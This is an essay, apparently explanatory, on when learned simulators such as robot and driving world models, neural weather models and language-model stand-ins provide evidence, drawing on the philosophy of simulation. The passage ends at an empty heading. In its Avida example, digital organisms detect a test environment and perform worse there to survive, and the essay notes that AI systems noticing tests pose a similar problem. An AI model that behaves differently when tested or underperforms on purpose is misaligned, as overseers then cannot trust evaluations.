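# When a learned model of the world can serve as evidence about the world

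## What is a learned simulator, and what makes its output evidence?

A learned simulator is a computer model, fitted to data, that generates a prediction of what would happen next in some system, such as the next images from a robot's camera, tomorrow's weather, or a customer's reply to a chatbot. AI developers use these models to test the software that controls a robot or a driverless car. They run the software in generated surroundings and use its behavior there to predict what it will do in the real world. A simulated test usually costs less than a real one, injures nobody, and can include events too rare to wait for. But the generated surroundings are themselves predictions, and errors in them can change how the software behaves.

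Computer simulation began in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, and philosophers have since proposed several definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives a narrow one, a program that approximates, step by step, how a mathematical model behaves. It also gives a looser one from the philosopher Stephan Hartmann, for whom a simulation "imitates one process by another process". The looser definition fits learned simulators better, because many contain no equations about their subject. A simulation's target is the real system or situation its users want to learn about. A rollout is a single run, step by step from a starting state.

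### Equations and data

Most simulators in the physical sciences start from theory. To simulate a storm, a modeler takes the equations for a moving fluid, divides the atmosphere into cells and time into short steps, and has the computer calculate each cell's next state from its present one. This method only approximates the equations. Some processes, such as cloud formation, are too small for the cells to capture, so the modeler substitutes a simpler formula with values that theory alone does not determine. But the program still rests mainly on physics that scientists established before anyone wrote it.

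A learned simulator uses patterns learned from data to predict the next state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an older system that solves physical equations and a newer one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), that was trained mainly on data going back to 1979 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the record and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. To forecast ten days ahead, the trained model makes forty of these predictions in a row, using each one as the input for the next. According to *Machine Learning*, a page in ECMWF's forecast guide, observations implicitly contain the physics of the atmosphere, but a model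 that learns from them does not necessarily reproduce that physics.

A learned model can still forecast as well as a physics-based one, or better. When ECMWF (2025) put AIFS into daily operation, it reported that the system outperformed leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, while using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a version for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which matches the skill of the physics-based system from week two to week six.

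The two kinds overlap, because a learned simulator's training data can come from a physics-based model. AIFS learned some of its physics indirectly, from ERA5, which is partly the product of a physics-based model that fills in the atmosphere between observations. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Zhang (2026) studied two versions of the neural climate model ACE2, one of which learned from another climate model's output instead of a record of the real atmosphere. By contrast, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) presents an experimental system that learned from observations alone and needs no physics-based estimate of the current weather to start from. A model that learned from a simulation can inherit that simulation's mistakes, so it is worth checking what data any learned simulator was trained on.

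### World models and other learned simulators

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how an agent's surroundings respond to the agent's actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some researchers apply the name to compact internal representations that never produce a picture. For testing, the predicted response to actions is essential. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes models that only generate plausible video, because a world model has to predict how the future depends on what the robot does.

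Video world models are the most common kind of learned simulator in robotics and driving. A robot world model takes recent camera images and a proposed arm movement, and generates the images that would follow. Waymo (2026), the driverless-car company, built its version on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce both camera images and the distance readings of lidar, a laser sensor. Its engineers can generate a tornado or an elephant on the road. They can also change what the car did in a recorded drive, to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.

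Neural weather models forecast days or weeks ahead, while neural climate models simulate years of climate. Both are much faster than their physics-based counterparts. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) notes that a neural climate model stores its behavior across a million to a billion weights trained together, that some of these models become numerically unstable in long runs, and that some underestimated past warming. Weather and climate models don't test AI systems, but they are relevant here because weather forecasters see within days whether a prediction came true, and climate scientists have long had to judge models whose most important predictions nobody can check yet.

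Language models can also act as simulators, because a program that continues text can continue a record of events. *False Prophets* (2026) describes models that stand in for a computer's command line. An AI agent issues a command, the model predicts the terminal's output from that command and the earlier exchanges, and no machine runs the command. With a different prompt, a language model plays a customer or answers a questionnaire as a member of the public might. Social scientists simulated people long before this by writing rules for them. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, squares of two colors on a chessboard followed simple preferences about their neighbors, and even mild preferences produced a fully segregated board. Schelling chose those rules himself, whereas a language model's rules, whatever they are, come from its training data.

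### Simulated surroundings and simulated subjects

Learned simulators enter AI testing in two ways, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Sometimes the system under test is real and only its surroundings are simulated. The policy, which is the rule or trained network that chooses an agent's actions, is the same one that would run on the physical robot. It receives a generated image and selects an action, the world model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) runs policies both in this loop and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real robot, from matching starting conditions. The two runs proceed independently after the start, so a slightly wrong image early on can lead the policy to a different action, which changes the images that follow. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes the usual check, which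 is to measure each policy's success rate in the real world and in the world model, then compute the correlation across policies. A high correlation shows that the simulator puts the policies in roughly the right order, but the success rates themselves may still be wrong. For example, a simulator that overstated every policy's success rate by 30 percentage points would still correlate perfectly.

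In other studies, researchers simulate the AI system or person they want to study. A pollster might have a language model answer as a 60-year-old farmer would, instead of surveying real farmers. A laboratory might train a small model to predict a larger model's replies and then study the small one. Here the simulator generates the behavior being studied, so any difference between the simulated and real behavior directly affects the conclusion.

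The same transcript can be used to study a real system or a simulated one. Suppose a developer lets a new chatbot talk to a language model playing an angry customer. If the developer wants to know whether the chatbot stays polite, the subject is the real chatbot, and the simulated customer only needs to provoke it as real angry customers would. To learn what makes angry customers give up and leave, however, the developer would be studying the simulated customer. Comparing the chatbot's politeness in simulation and in service would support the conclusion about the chatbot, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether real customers leave when the simulated ones do.

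### When a simulated result is evidence

The same test applies to both uses. A simulated result supports a hypothesis about the target to the extent that the result is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. James Hawthorne states the general principle, the law of likelihood, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, and points out that the strength of the evidence depends only on this ratio. A result with a probability of 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under its rival is exactly as strong evidence as one with probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002.

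Take a simulator that screens AI systems before release and flags those that fail in simulation. Suppose it flags 80% of the systems that would really fail and 20% of those that would not, and suppose that 10% of all systems would really fail. Among 1,000 systems the numbers come out like this:

| | Would really fail | Would not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
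| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 flagged systems, 80 would fail, or about 31%. Of the 740 with a clean result, 20 would fail, or about 2.7%. Odds give the same answer, because the odds after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds of failure start at 1 to 9. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9. A clean result has a ratio of 20/80, or 1/4, which lowers them to 1 to 36.

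Failure is therefore still less likely than not after a flag from this fairly good simulator, because the starting probability, or prior, was low. If only 1% of systems would fail, the same flag would raise the probability of failure to about 4%.

If the simulator flags both groups equally often, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10% whatever the result, even if the simulator's images are indistinguishable from film.

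Something close to this happens in practice. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a released world model could tell failed robot runs from successful ones. The researchers took successful demonstrations, altered the movements (by making the gripper let go too early, for instance), and ran the altered versions to find out which ones failed. They counted a predicted value of 0.5 or less as a prediction of failure. On one set of tasks, LIBERO-10, the model flagged 97.5% of the failing runs but also 99.7% of the successful ones. On another set, LIBERO-Goal, it flagged about 21% of the failures and 30.5% of the successes, so a flag was, if anything, a slight sign that the robot would succeed. Further training on verified failures and successes changed the LIBERO-Goal figures to about 70% and 38%. With a prior probability of failure of 10%, a flag from the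 retrained model would raise that probability to about 17%, and a clean result would lower it to about 5%. The retrained model's output is therefore evidence, though weak, and it is evidence about another simulator, because the outcomes in these tests came from LIBERO, a conventional simulation, and not from a physical robot.

A simulator's likelihood ratio depends on the particular result and the hypothesis being tested. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to collect a cloth. In the reference run, the robot drops the cloth, but in the world model it tries to grasp the basket instead. The simulation correctly predicts that the policy fails, but an engineer who used it to find out why would fix the wrong problem.

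Repeated rollouts add less evidence than they seem to. Two independent flags with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of 16, but a hundred rollouts of one simulator are not independent. If the model has the friction of a cup wrong, every rollout shares that error. More rollouts show more precisely what happens in the simulator, but beyond some point they provide almost no further evidence about the target.

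Not all statisticians accept the law of likelihood. Hawthorne notes that the classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects it, and *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) argues against it as an account of evidence. This dispute matters less for simulations. The philosopher Wendy Parker, who draws on the critics' side, proposes that the central question is whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis were false. In the screening example, the relevant figure is the 20%. Parker also complains that much evaluation of simulations consists of just looking at their output beside observations. This can show that the two are similar, but not how often the simulator would produce the same result in error.

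### The missing rates

The example assumed the 80% and 20% rates. A developer with a real simulator usually does not know either rate, and the conclusion is very sensitive to them. With the prior still at 10% and the first rate at 80%, a flag means an 82% chance of failure if the simulator flags 2% of the systems that would not fail, but only a 15% chance if it flags half of them.

Measuring the rates requires systems whose real outcomes are already known, including a fair number that failed. Xu and colleagues could produce hundreds of failures in LIBERO, but each of their two main evaluations on a physical robot arm had only 15 failing sequences. Developers simulate car crashes and harmful acts by AI agents specifically to avoid having to collect such failures in the real world.

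Rates from past systems may not carry over to a new one either. "Would really fail" covers many kinds of failure, and the 80% is an average over the mixture the developer happened to have. A new system may fail in ways that the simulator reproduces badly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) makes the related point that a simulator tuned on familiar robot policies may misjudge one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Developers usually most want to test their newest system, but nobody has yet observed the real outcomes needed to calculate either rate for it.

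## Is running a simulation a kind of experiment?

A developer who cannot measure how often a simulator errs might look for another reason to trust it. People who run simulations often describe their work as experimenting. They change a setting, run the program and see what happens. If a simulation is an experiment, its results may deserve the same trust that scientists place in experiments.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims about simulations and experiments. The identity thesis is that computer simulations literally are experiments. The dependence thesis is that being an experiment would be a reason to think that a simulation can provide warrant, or justification, for a belief about the world. In the weak version it would be a good reason, in the strong version the best reason, and in the strongest version the only reason. Someone who holds the strongest version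 and denies the identity thesis has to conclude that simulations justify no beliefs about the world. But the identity thesis could be true without the dependence thesis. A simulation could be an experiment on a computer, while something else explains why its results hold for storms.

### Experiments on a computer

People have compared simulations to experiments since scientific computing began. In *Simulated Experiments*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg (2003) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's complaint that physicists had to run difficult experiments to find facts they should have been able to calculate from known equations. Von Neumann regarded the wind tunnel as a computing device. Once computers could replace some wind tunnels, it was natural to think of the program as a virtual wind tunnel and each run as an experiment in it.

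Steve Norton and Frederick Suppe argued in 2001 that simulations are experiments and can justify beliefs for that reason. Their account requires a strict formal relation, called realization, between the computer, the model and the physical system. As Winsberg explains it, every state of the system must correspond to a state of the computer. Several states of the system may share one computer state, but the correspondence has to preserve behavior. If a storm goes from one condition to another, the computer must go from the state that stands for the first to the state that stands for the second.

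Few simulations meet this condition. In a simulated shock wave, for example, important effects occur at scales too small for the program's grid, so modelers add assumptions they know to be false to get the rest of the flow right. A video world model has the further difficulty that objects with different physical properties can look the same in its starting image. If two cups look alike but differ in weight, they behave differently when a robot lifts them, so no single prediction from that image can be right for both.

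Winsberg's deeper objection is that the account begs the question. It assumes that a scientist first writes a program that accurately mimics the system and then experiments on the program, but the scientist still needs to find out whether the program does mimic the system. Winsberg borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein, in which a painting could serve as a mirror for someone who happened to stand in the painted posture, but that person would already have to know the posture.

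In *Does matter really matter?*, Wendy Parker (2009) defends a weaker version of the identity thesis. She defines a simulation as a sequence of states that represents another sequence of states, and an experiment as an investigation in which someone intervenes on a system and observes how it changes. A scientist who sets a computer's starting state and watches what follows is therefore experimenting on the programmed computer, a physical object. Her claim doesn't assume that the program is accurate, so it avoids Winsberg's objection.

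In *Are computer simulations experiments?* (2017), Claus Beisbart accepts a similar definition but reaches the opposite conclusion. He holds that a person experiments on something only if she intervenes on it and observes it, both in order to learn how it reacts. An astronomer who reads "1.2" on a printout learns the temperature of a simulated star. She learns nothing about the processor, and if she sent the job to a network, she may not even know which machine ran it. She doesn't observe the real star either. Beisbart concludes that she is experimenting on neither the computer nor the star.

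Parker attends to the hardware because computers malfunction, which can spoil a result. Beisbart replies that the same is true of storing a file and opening it later, which nobody would call an experiment. He also admits that words such as "observe" have borderline cases, so a determined defender could stretch them to save the identity thesis.

His argument against the dependence thesis is harder to avoid. He imagines a mathematical genius who could carry out a program's calculations in her head as quickly as a computer, with the same kinds of error. Scientists could use her answers for everything they now use the simulation for, without anyone having experimented on a machine. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2008), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, likewise deny that running on a physical machine explains why a simulation informs us about its target. They look for the explanation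 in what the program's states mean. So even if every simulation is an experiment on a computer, that fact gives no reason to believe what it predicts about a storm.

### Objects, targets and what they have in common

Other philosophers have tried to distinguish simulation from experiment, often to show why experiments deserve more trust. Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch wrote in 1999 that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest, such as certain chemicals, while someone running a simulation experiments with a model.

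Experimenters often do not work directly on the thing they want to learn about. Winsberg (2008), in *A tale of two methods*, imagines two physicists who study how fluids interact at supersonic speeds, one with a tank of fluid and the other with a computer. Both want to learn about jets of gas falling into black holes, but neither can manipulate a black hole. Winsberg calls the thing a researcher manipulates and observes the object of the study, and the thing the researcher wants to learn about its target. In Mendel's experiments, for example, the objects were pea plants and the target was heredity in general.

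A study has internal validity if the researcher has learned something true about the object studied, undistorted by outside interference. It has external validity if the finding also holds for the target, the thing the object stands in for. A physicist who uses a tank of fluid to study black holes might measure the fluid perfectly and still be wrong about black holes. She needs an argument that connects the two, and so does a physicist who studies black holes with a computer simulation.

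Francesco Guala accepted that experiments and simulations both need such an argument, but thought that they rely on different kinds of similarity. He proposed that in an experiment, the object and target are similar at a deep, material level, and the same material causes operate in both, while in a simulation the similarity is only abstract and formal. The tank contains real fluids with real densities, whereas the computer contains silicon and wire. Mary Morgan further concluded that experiments support stronger inferences because they are made of the same stuff as the world.

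Winsberg takes up two problems that Parker had raised. The first is that any two things share some material properties, so the similarity would have to be relevant. Engineers simulate silicon devices on computers that contain silicon chips, but this shared material doesn't make the results more reliable, since the program would run equally well on a gallium arsenide chip. The second is that Guala's definition doesn't allow for failed experiments. It requires a real material similarity, so a study that turns out to lack one was never an experiment. Galileo used a weight dropped on a moving ship to argue about how a weight would fall from a tower on a turning Earth. A critic who doubted that the same causes operate in both cases would have had to say that Galileo had not run an experiment.

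The same object can need different arguments when it is used to study different targets. Emily Parke's *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (2014) discusses a real example, Richard Lenski's long-running study of evolution, which began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of *E. coli* bacteria. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate in three of the populations had risen about a hundredfold. Biologists inferred that the same mechanism might explain high mutation rates in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. That inference depends on the bacteria in the flasks being closely related to those outside.

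Lenski's group also noticed that average cell size increased in sudden steps, and suggested that rare beneficial mutations might explain similar sudden changes in the fossil record. This second inference depended on whether ancient populations had also lived in constant environments where beneficial mutations were rare, not on what the organisms were made of. Parke concludes that we can't judge how far a study's findings extend from the label "experiment" alone.

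Parker reached a compatible view in 2009, that the object studied and its target must be similar in the respects relevant to the question, but those similarities need not be material. A simulation of the solar system based on Newton's laws contains no planets, but it predicts their orbits better than almost any laboratory apparatus could.

Morgan's preference for the same stuff is still partly right. When researchers know little about a system, they don't know which similarities matter, and a sample of the real thing is likely to have some they would never have thought to include in a simulation. Parke gives the example of new drug combinations, for which tests on mice, or better still human volunteers, provide more reliable evidence than a simulated body. But chemists know enough to calculate the angles between atoms in a familiar molecule, and an experiment would add expense without adding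 much confidence.

### Whether a simulation can contradict its makers

Morgan's second argument for experiments was that people in a laboratory may do something that no existing theory explains. She called such results confounding. A mathematical model may give results that the economist who built it didn't expect, but Morgan called these only surprising, because the economist can trace them back to her own assumptions.

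Parke objects that this makes the difference depend on what a researcher happens to know, so that one study could be an experiment for one person and a simulation for another. Large climate models have so many contributors that perhaps nobody understands all of their rules. Simulations also produce results that their makers plainly did not plan. In Avida, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory, researchers wanted a population that could not adapt. They ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed those with beneficial mutations. The population kept evolving anyway. The organisms had developed a way to detect the test environment's inputs, and they performed worse there, which kept them alive. (AI systems that notice a test raise a similar problem.)

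Adrian Currie repaired Morgan's argument by making the difference between experiments and simulations independent of the researcher's state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines surprise as a kind of progress in knowledge instead of a feeling, and he attributes the special surprise of experiments to the contact between theoretical knowledge and the world. The Avida researchers learned something about Avida, but no observation of a living organism had contradicted their expectations.

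Currie's version of Morgan's standard works better for learned simulators. Nobody wrote the rules of a video world model, so its output can baffle the people who trained it, and they may never find the cause. Such a model can therefore confound by Morgan's original standard. But if a generated robot arm passes through a table, the engineers have found a fault in the model and haven't learned anything about real tables.

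Beisbart makes a related point about what he calls over-control. A result is over-controlled if the assumptions needed to run the study already imply it. In the 1880s Michelson and Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that many physicists thought carried light, but detected none. None of the many assumptions behind their set-up implied that result. To simulate the experiment, a physicist would have had to assume something about whether the Earth moves through the ether, and the program would have computed the consequences of that assumption. A simulation therefore cannot refute its own assumptions without outside data. It can conflict with someone else's assumptions, but this counts against them only if there is an independent reason to believe the simulation.

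In a learned simulator, the weights take the place of a written list of assumptions because, together with the starting state and any random draws, they determine what the simulator generates.

### Where the warrant comes from

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, proposes that simulations are arguments, which would explain how they can justify conclusions without being experiments. The premises describe the starting conditions and how the system changes, and the conclusion describes its later state. On this view, a simulation is exactly as trustworthy as its premises and its arithmetic. *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments* (Arnold, 2011) states a similar position in its title.

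Parker (2020) argues in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* that people can learn something new from a simulation, even if it only draws out what its premises contain, as an argument does. She calls simulation results higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. A patient who hears from a reliable pathologist that a tumor is benign has good reason to believe it, even if he has never seen the tissue and could not interpret it. Similarly, someone who reads a reliable forecast of 22°C learns something about tomorrow that she could not have worked out from what she knew, because the forecast stands in for weather observations that other people collected.

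Parker wrote about models built from equations, but her account suits learned simulators well, since their training data are also evidence collected earlier. It also shows that such a simulator can mislead when its training data have no bearing on the question. Its prediction is then worth little, like a pathologist's report on the wrong patient's tissue.

Winsberg proposes a different way to distinguish experiments from simulations, based on how researchers justify applying their results to the target. The physicist with the tank argues that her fluid and the gas jet are the same kind of system. Her colleague argues that he knows how to build good models of gas jets. He relies on the theory of fluids, physical intuition about which effects he can ignore, and computational tricks that have worked before. Winsberg counts a study as a simulation if the argument for its external validity rests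 on principles for modeling the target. A failed simulation still counts as one, because the definition concerns the argument researchers give, not whether it is sound. The definition doesn't rank the two methods, but Winsberg does give experiments priority in one respect, since scientists came to trust their modeling principles by testing them against experiments and observations.

Margaret Morrison argued that much of what physicists call experiment consists of work on numbers after a detector or telescope has collected the data. Physicists and people who run simulations both vary parameters, adjust inputs and compare values within a theory. Anyone who dismisses simulation for working this way would also have to dismiss a good deal of particle physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramón Alvarado replies that this may only move the problem, because it leaves open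 how either practice connects with the real system. Morrison's comparison also leaves out that a detector can register a particle the theory did not allow for, while a simulation running on its own receives no such correction.

Alvarado thinks that simulations are instruments rather than models or experiments. A simulation has to run, whereas a model can remain a blueprint. A simulation can also serve an experiment without being one, as a microscope does. On this view, people should come to trust a simulation as they would a new instrument, by refining and calibrating it. Trust in its builders or their mathematics doesn't automatically extend to the simulation. The proposal dates from 2023, and philosophers have not yet criticized it much. One limit of the comparison is that most simulators, unlike thermometers, receive nothing from their target once they start to run, so trust in them has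 to depend more on calibration against past cases.

### A real policy in generated surroundings

These distinctions give different answers for the two ways AI developers use learned simulators. Suppose first that a company connects its driving software to a world model and generates an elephant on the road. The company chooses the software's inputs, records what the software does, and wants to know how it reacts. This meets all of Beisbart's conditions, so it is an experiment on the software. If the company tests the same version, with the same settings, that it will release, it doesn't have to argue that the tested software resembles the released software, because they are the same software, even if the copies run on different machines.

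The company can run the test without assuming anything about how the software will react to each image, so over-control is not a problem here, even though the software's weights may fully determine that reaction. Beisbart says the same of a fluid whose equations a physicist knows but cannot solve. Watching the fluid is still an experiment, and it can prove the physicist's expectations wrong.

Such a study is partly an experiment and partly a simulation, because the software is real but its surroundings are generated. Suppose the software brakes in 95 of 100 rollouts, and the generated car stops short of the elephant in 90. The 95 is an observation of how the real software reacted to the images it received. The 90 also depends on the world model's predictions about tires, brakes and wet asphalt, whose behavior the company did not observe. Observation and prediction are harder to separate in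 longer rollouts, because the software and the world model keep reacting to each other.

The nearest parallel may be the classroom experiments in which economists had real students trade in an artificial market. To draw conclusions about real markets, the economists still had to argue that people behave similarly in both. The driving company likewise has to argue that its software would react to a real elephant as it did to a generated one.

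How much the company has to justify depends on what it claims. A single rollout in which the software ignores the elephant proves that some sequence of images makes it do so. To claim that this would happen on a road, the company needs a reason to think real cameras could produce images similar enough to have the same effect. To claim how often it would happen, the company needs much more, including simulations in which different weather and traffic conditions, and elephants, appear about as often as they do on real roads.

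### A simulated person or AI system

When a pollster has a language model answer as a 60-year-old farmer, she can be running an experiment on the model, but not on farmers, because nobody questions or observes a farmer. If she changes the age in the prompt to 30 and the answers shift, she has learned how the model reacts to a change of age. Parker's modest identity thesis is true of this study, but that doesn't help her learn how farmers would answer.

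A small model that stands in for a larger one might be a good guide to some questions and a poor guide to others, as a mouse is for a human patient. It can look like a better case because both models are neural networks and may share a design, but Winsberg's example of the silicon chips is a reason not to trust that resemblance. The shared design doesn't show which questions the small model is a good guide to.

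Simulated surveys also have the problem of over-control. If the language model has learned a stereotype in training, such as that older farmers oppose a new environmental rule, the survey will reproduce it, however many simulated farmers it includes. Only answers from real farmers could show that the stereotype is wrong.

Simulated respondents can still be useful, just as a simulated solar system can be useful without containing planets. If a simulated public had closely matched real surveys on similar questions, it could be better evidence than a real survey of thirty badly chosen people. The pollster would then be giving the kind of argument Winsberg describes, but without the theory that supports much of it. Winsberg's physicist could cite the theory of fluids as well as past success. No comparable theory predicts a farmer's opinions, or everything that might happen in a kitchen where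 a robot works, so the people who build these simulators have to rely mostly on their training data and whatever record of success they have.

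## What justifies trust in a simulator that was not built from theory?

Scientists trusted the results of ordinary simulations long before anyone trained a simulator on data. In Winsberg's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, the basis for that trust is downward, motley and autonomous.

Winsberg describes the justification for trusting a simulation as downward, motley and autonomous. It is downward because modelers start from an accepted theory and work down to the particular case. It is motley because they also rely on approximations, trial-and-error calibration and deliberate fictions, such as artificial viscosity, which treats a fluid as much thicker than it is. It is autonomous because modelers mostly simulate things they have few observations of, so they cannot justify a result just by comparing it with data. Winsberg thinks long and successful use can justify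 trust even in the fictions, as it does for laboratory instruments.

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, reply that none of this is special to computers, since physicists also put fudge factors into models they solve with pencil and paper. They add that building a model this way does not make it credible. Real-business-cycle models in economics start from theory, go beyond the data and contain many approximations, but their results have a poor reputation. Winsberg answers that the combination of all three features is new. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, also argues that simulation raises new philosophical issues.

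Both sides agree, however, that a physics simulation gets part of its credibility from the theory behind it. Frigg and Reiss add that it may lose some of this credibility when programmers alter the equations so that a computer can handle them. A learned simulator gets little credibility from theory. Its construction is still motley, since engineers choose the network's design, clean the data and decide when to stop training. Whether it is autonomous depends on its use. Forecasters can compare AIFS with the real weather every day, but a company that simulates fatal crashes has few real ones to compare them with.

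### Verification and validation without equations

To decide whether to trust a simulation, engineers usually check whether the program solves its equations correctly (verification) and whether the equations represent the target well enough for the intended use (validation).

Verification itself has two parts. In code verification, engineers check that the program carries out the intended algorithm. In solution verification, they check that the algorithm's output is close to the true solution of the equations. They seldom know the true solution, so they make the grid cells and time steps smaller and see whether the output settles down. Validation consists mainly of comparing output with observations, sometimes for one component at a time. (Oreskes and colleagues objected in 1994 that the word "validation" encourages too much confidence.)

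Winsberg doubts that anyone can test a simulation's equations and its calculation separately. Modelers sometimes choose equations whose errors cancel the errors of the calculation, so neither would pass a test alone. Frigg and Reiss answer that the two are still worth separating. If a simulation fails to match the data, its makers need to know which part to repair. If it does match, two errors may have canceled out, and they may not cancel in the next application. They concede that simulation brings a new difficulty to modeling, because a wrong answer from an exactly solvable model must come from its assumptions, while a wrong answer from a simulation may come from the assumptions, the calculation or both.

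Solution verification doesn't apply to a purely learned simulator, because there is no equation whose solution the output should approach. Engineers also can't shrink the time step to see whether the output converges. In AIFS, for example, the six-hour step is part of what the network learned. Engineers can still verify the code, such as by checking that the released weights are the ones they tested and that a faster chip gives the same output. But these checks show only that the computer is running the network correctly, and a network trained on badly mislabeled data would pass them.

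Trust in a simulator that was not built from theory rests almost entirely on validation, and its faults are harder to locate than those of a simulator built from theory. If a video model lets a cup fall through a table, the cause could be too few tables in the training data, a design that loses track of hidden objects, or training that ended too soon.

### Trust without inspection

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know everything about it that matters for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits make that knowledge impossible. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, explain that to have that knowledge she would need access to every step and the ability to check them all in a finite time. A programmer who understands the hardware could do this for a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do it for a storm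 simulation.

Julian Newman argues that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, since a well-designed program consists of modules that people can test and correct separately. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details, because a programmer who uses a module normally ignores how it works inside. Newman's remedy of modular design is hard to apply to a learned simulator, because training adjusts the weights together and no engineer assigns a job to each group of them.

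One response to opacity is to trust simulations by default. People rely on their eyes and on what others tell them without first proving that these sources are reliable, and some philosophers, including Beisbart, hold that we are entitled to trust simulations in the same way. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, compares this entitlement to a driver's right to assume that cross traffic will stop when her light is green. He argues that such an entitlement has never been enough to make a device a scientific instrument. He and John Symons point out that nobody trusts a particular person's calculations just because the rules of arithmetic are sound.

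Alvarado requires strong theoretical principles, well-curated data and empirical evidence for the results. A learned simulator will often fail the first requirement. Someone who accepts his standard must then either reject the simulator as a scientific instrument or explain why better data and more evidence can make up for the missing theory.

Durán and Formanek's own answer, computational reliabilism, comes closer to such an explanation. It adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say why the process works. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis (checking whether a result survives changes to the model), a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

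A track record is the most natural defense of a learned weather model like AIFS, since forecasters can count its errors without understanding its weights. But the four sources of trust support a learned simulator less than one built from equations. Much of verification is missing because there are no governing equations to check the code against. Robustness analysis is weaker because several networks may agree only because they learned from the same flawed record. Experts can notice when a simulated cup falls through a table, but they don't know what the weights should be. The track record remains, but retraining may change the simulator enough to make its old record a poor guide.

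Symons and Jack Horner have a more general objection. Engineers often test a sample of something to estimate how often the rest will fail. Symons and Horner think this can break down for software, because programs contain conditional instructions ("if this, do that"). Just 27 yes-or-no branches in a row can produce 2²⁷, or about 134 million, paths. Testing them all is impractical, and an error on one path need not show up on any other.

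The objection applies differently to a neural network, which performs much the same arithmetic for every input and has few branches of this kind. It can still go wrong on small groups of inputs that nobody thought to test. Random sampling gives some protection, because if an engineer draws 300 cases at random from the situations in which the simulator will be used and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below about 1%, however complicated the program is. But she has no such sample before a new AI system is released.

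Alvarado has more recently argued that to judge a device's reliability, people need to know how it fails as well as how often. Two driving simulators might each mispredict 2% of encounters with pedestrians, one at random and the other with all its errors occurring when somebody steps out from behind a parked van. Only the first is useful for studying pedestrians hidden by vans. A reliabilist could calculate a separate error rate for those encounters, but would first have to suspect that they were a problem. Knowing where the errors come from makes it easier to choose which rates to measure.

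### Evidence that connects the model to its target

Emily Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty limits our understanding more than opacity does. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to its target.

Schelling's chessboard model is easy to understand, but it still needs evidence connecting it to the world. Anyone can follow its rules, but the program alone provides no evidence that mild preferences segregated a particular city. Conversely, a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs may be opaque, but doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease. Sullivan contrasts this network with one that researchers trained to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There was little independent evidence that it relied on the shape of the face,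 as the researchers suggested, instead of grooming or other choices.

Sullivan is concerned with understanding why something happens, while a developer may want only a correct prediction. But the developer also needs evidence that what the simulator learned in training is connected to the behavior she wants to predict.

Parker asks how likely a simulation would be to give the same result if that result were wrong. Her question comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a false claim would probably fail. Parker wants people who evaluate simulations to list the standard ways a simulation can go wrong and devise a check for each. The same reasoning applies to claims about the simulator itself. If a model that had learned nothing about streets would also pass a test of street knowledge, passing is no evidence that a model has learned them.

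*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a very weak test, which checks whether a program makes legal moves in a variant of Connect Four. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that ignores the board and chooses columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A near-perfect score on this test is therefore no evidence that a program keeps track of the game.

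### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

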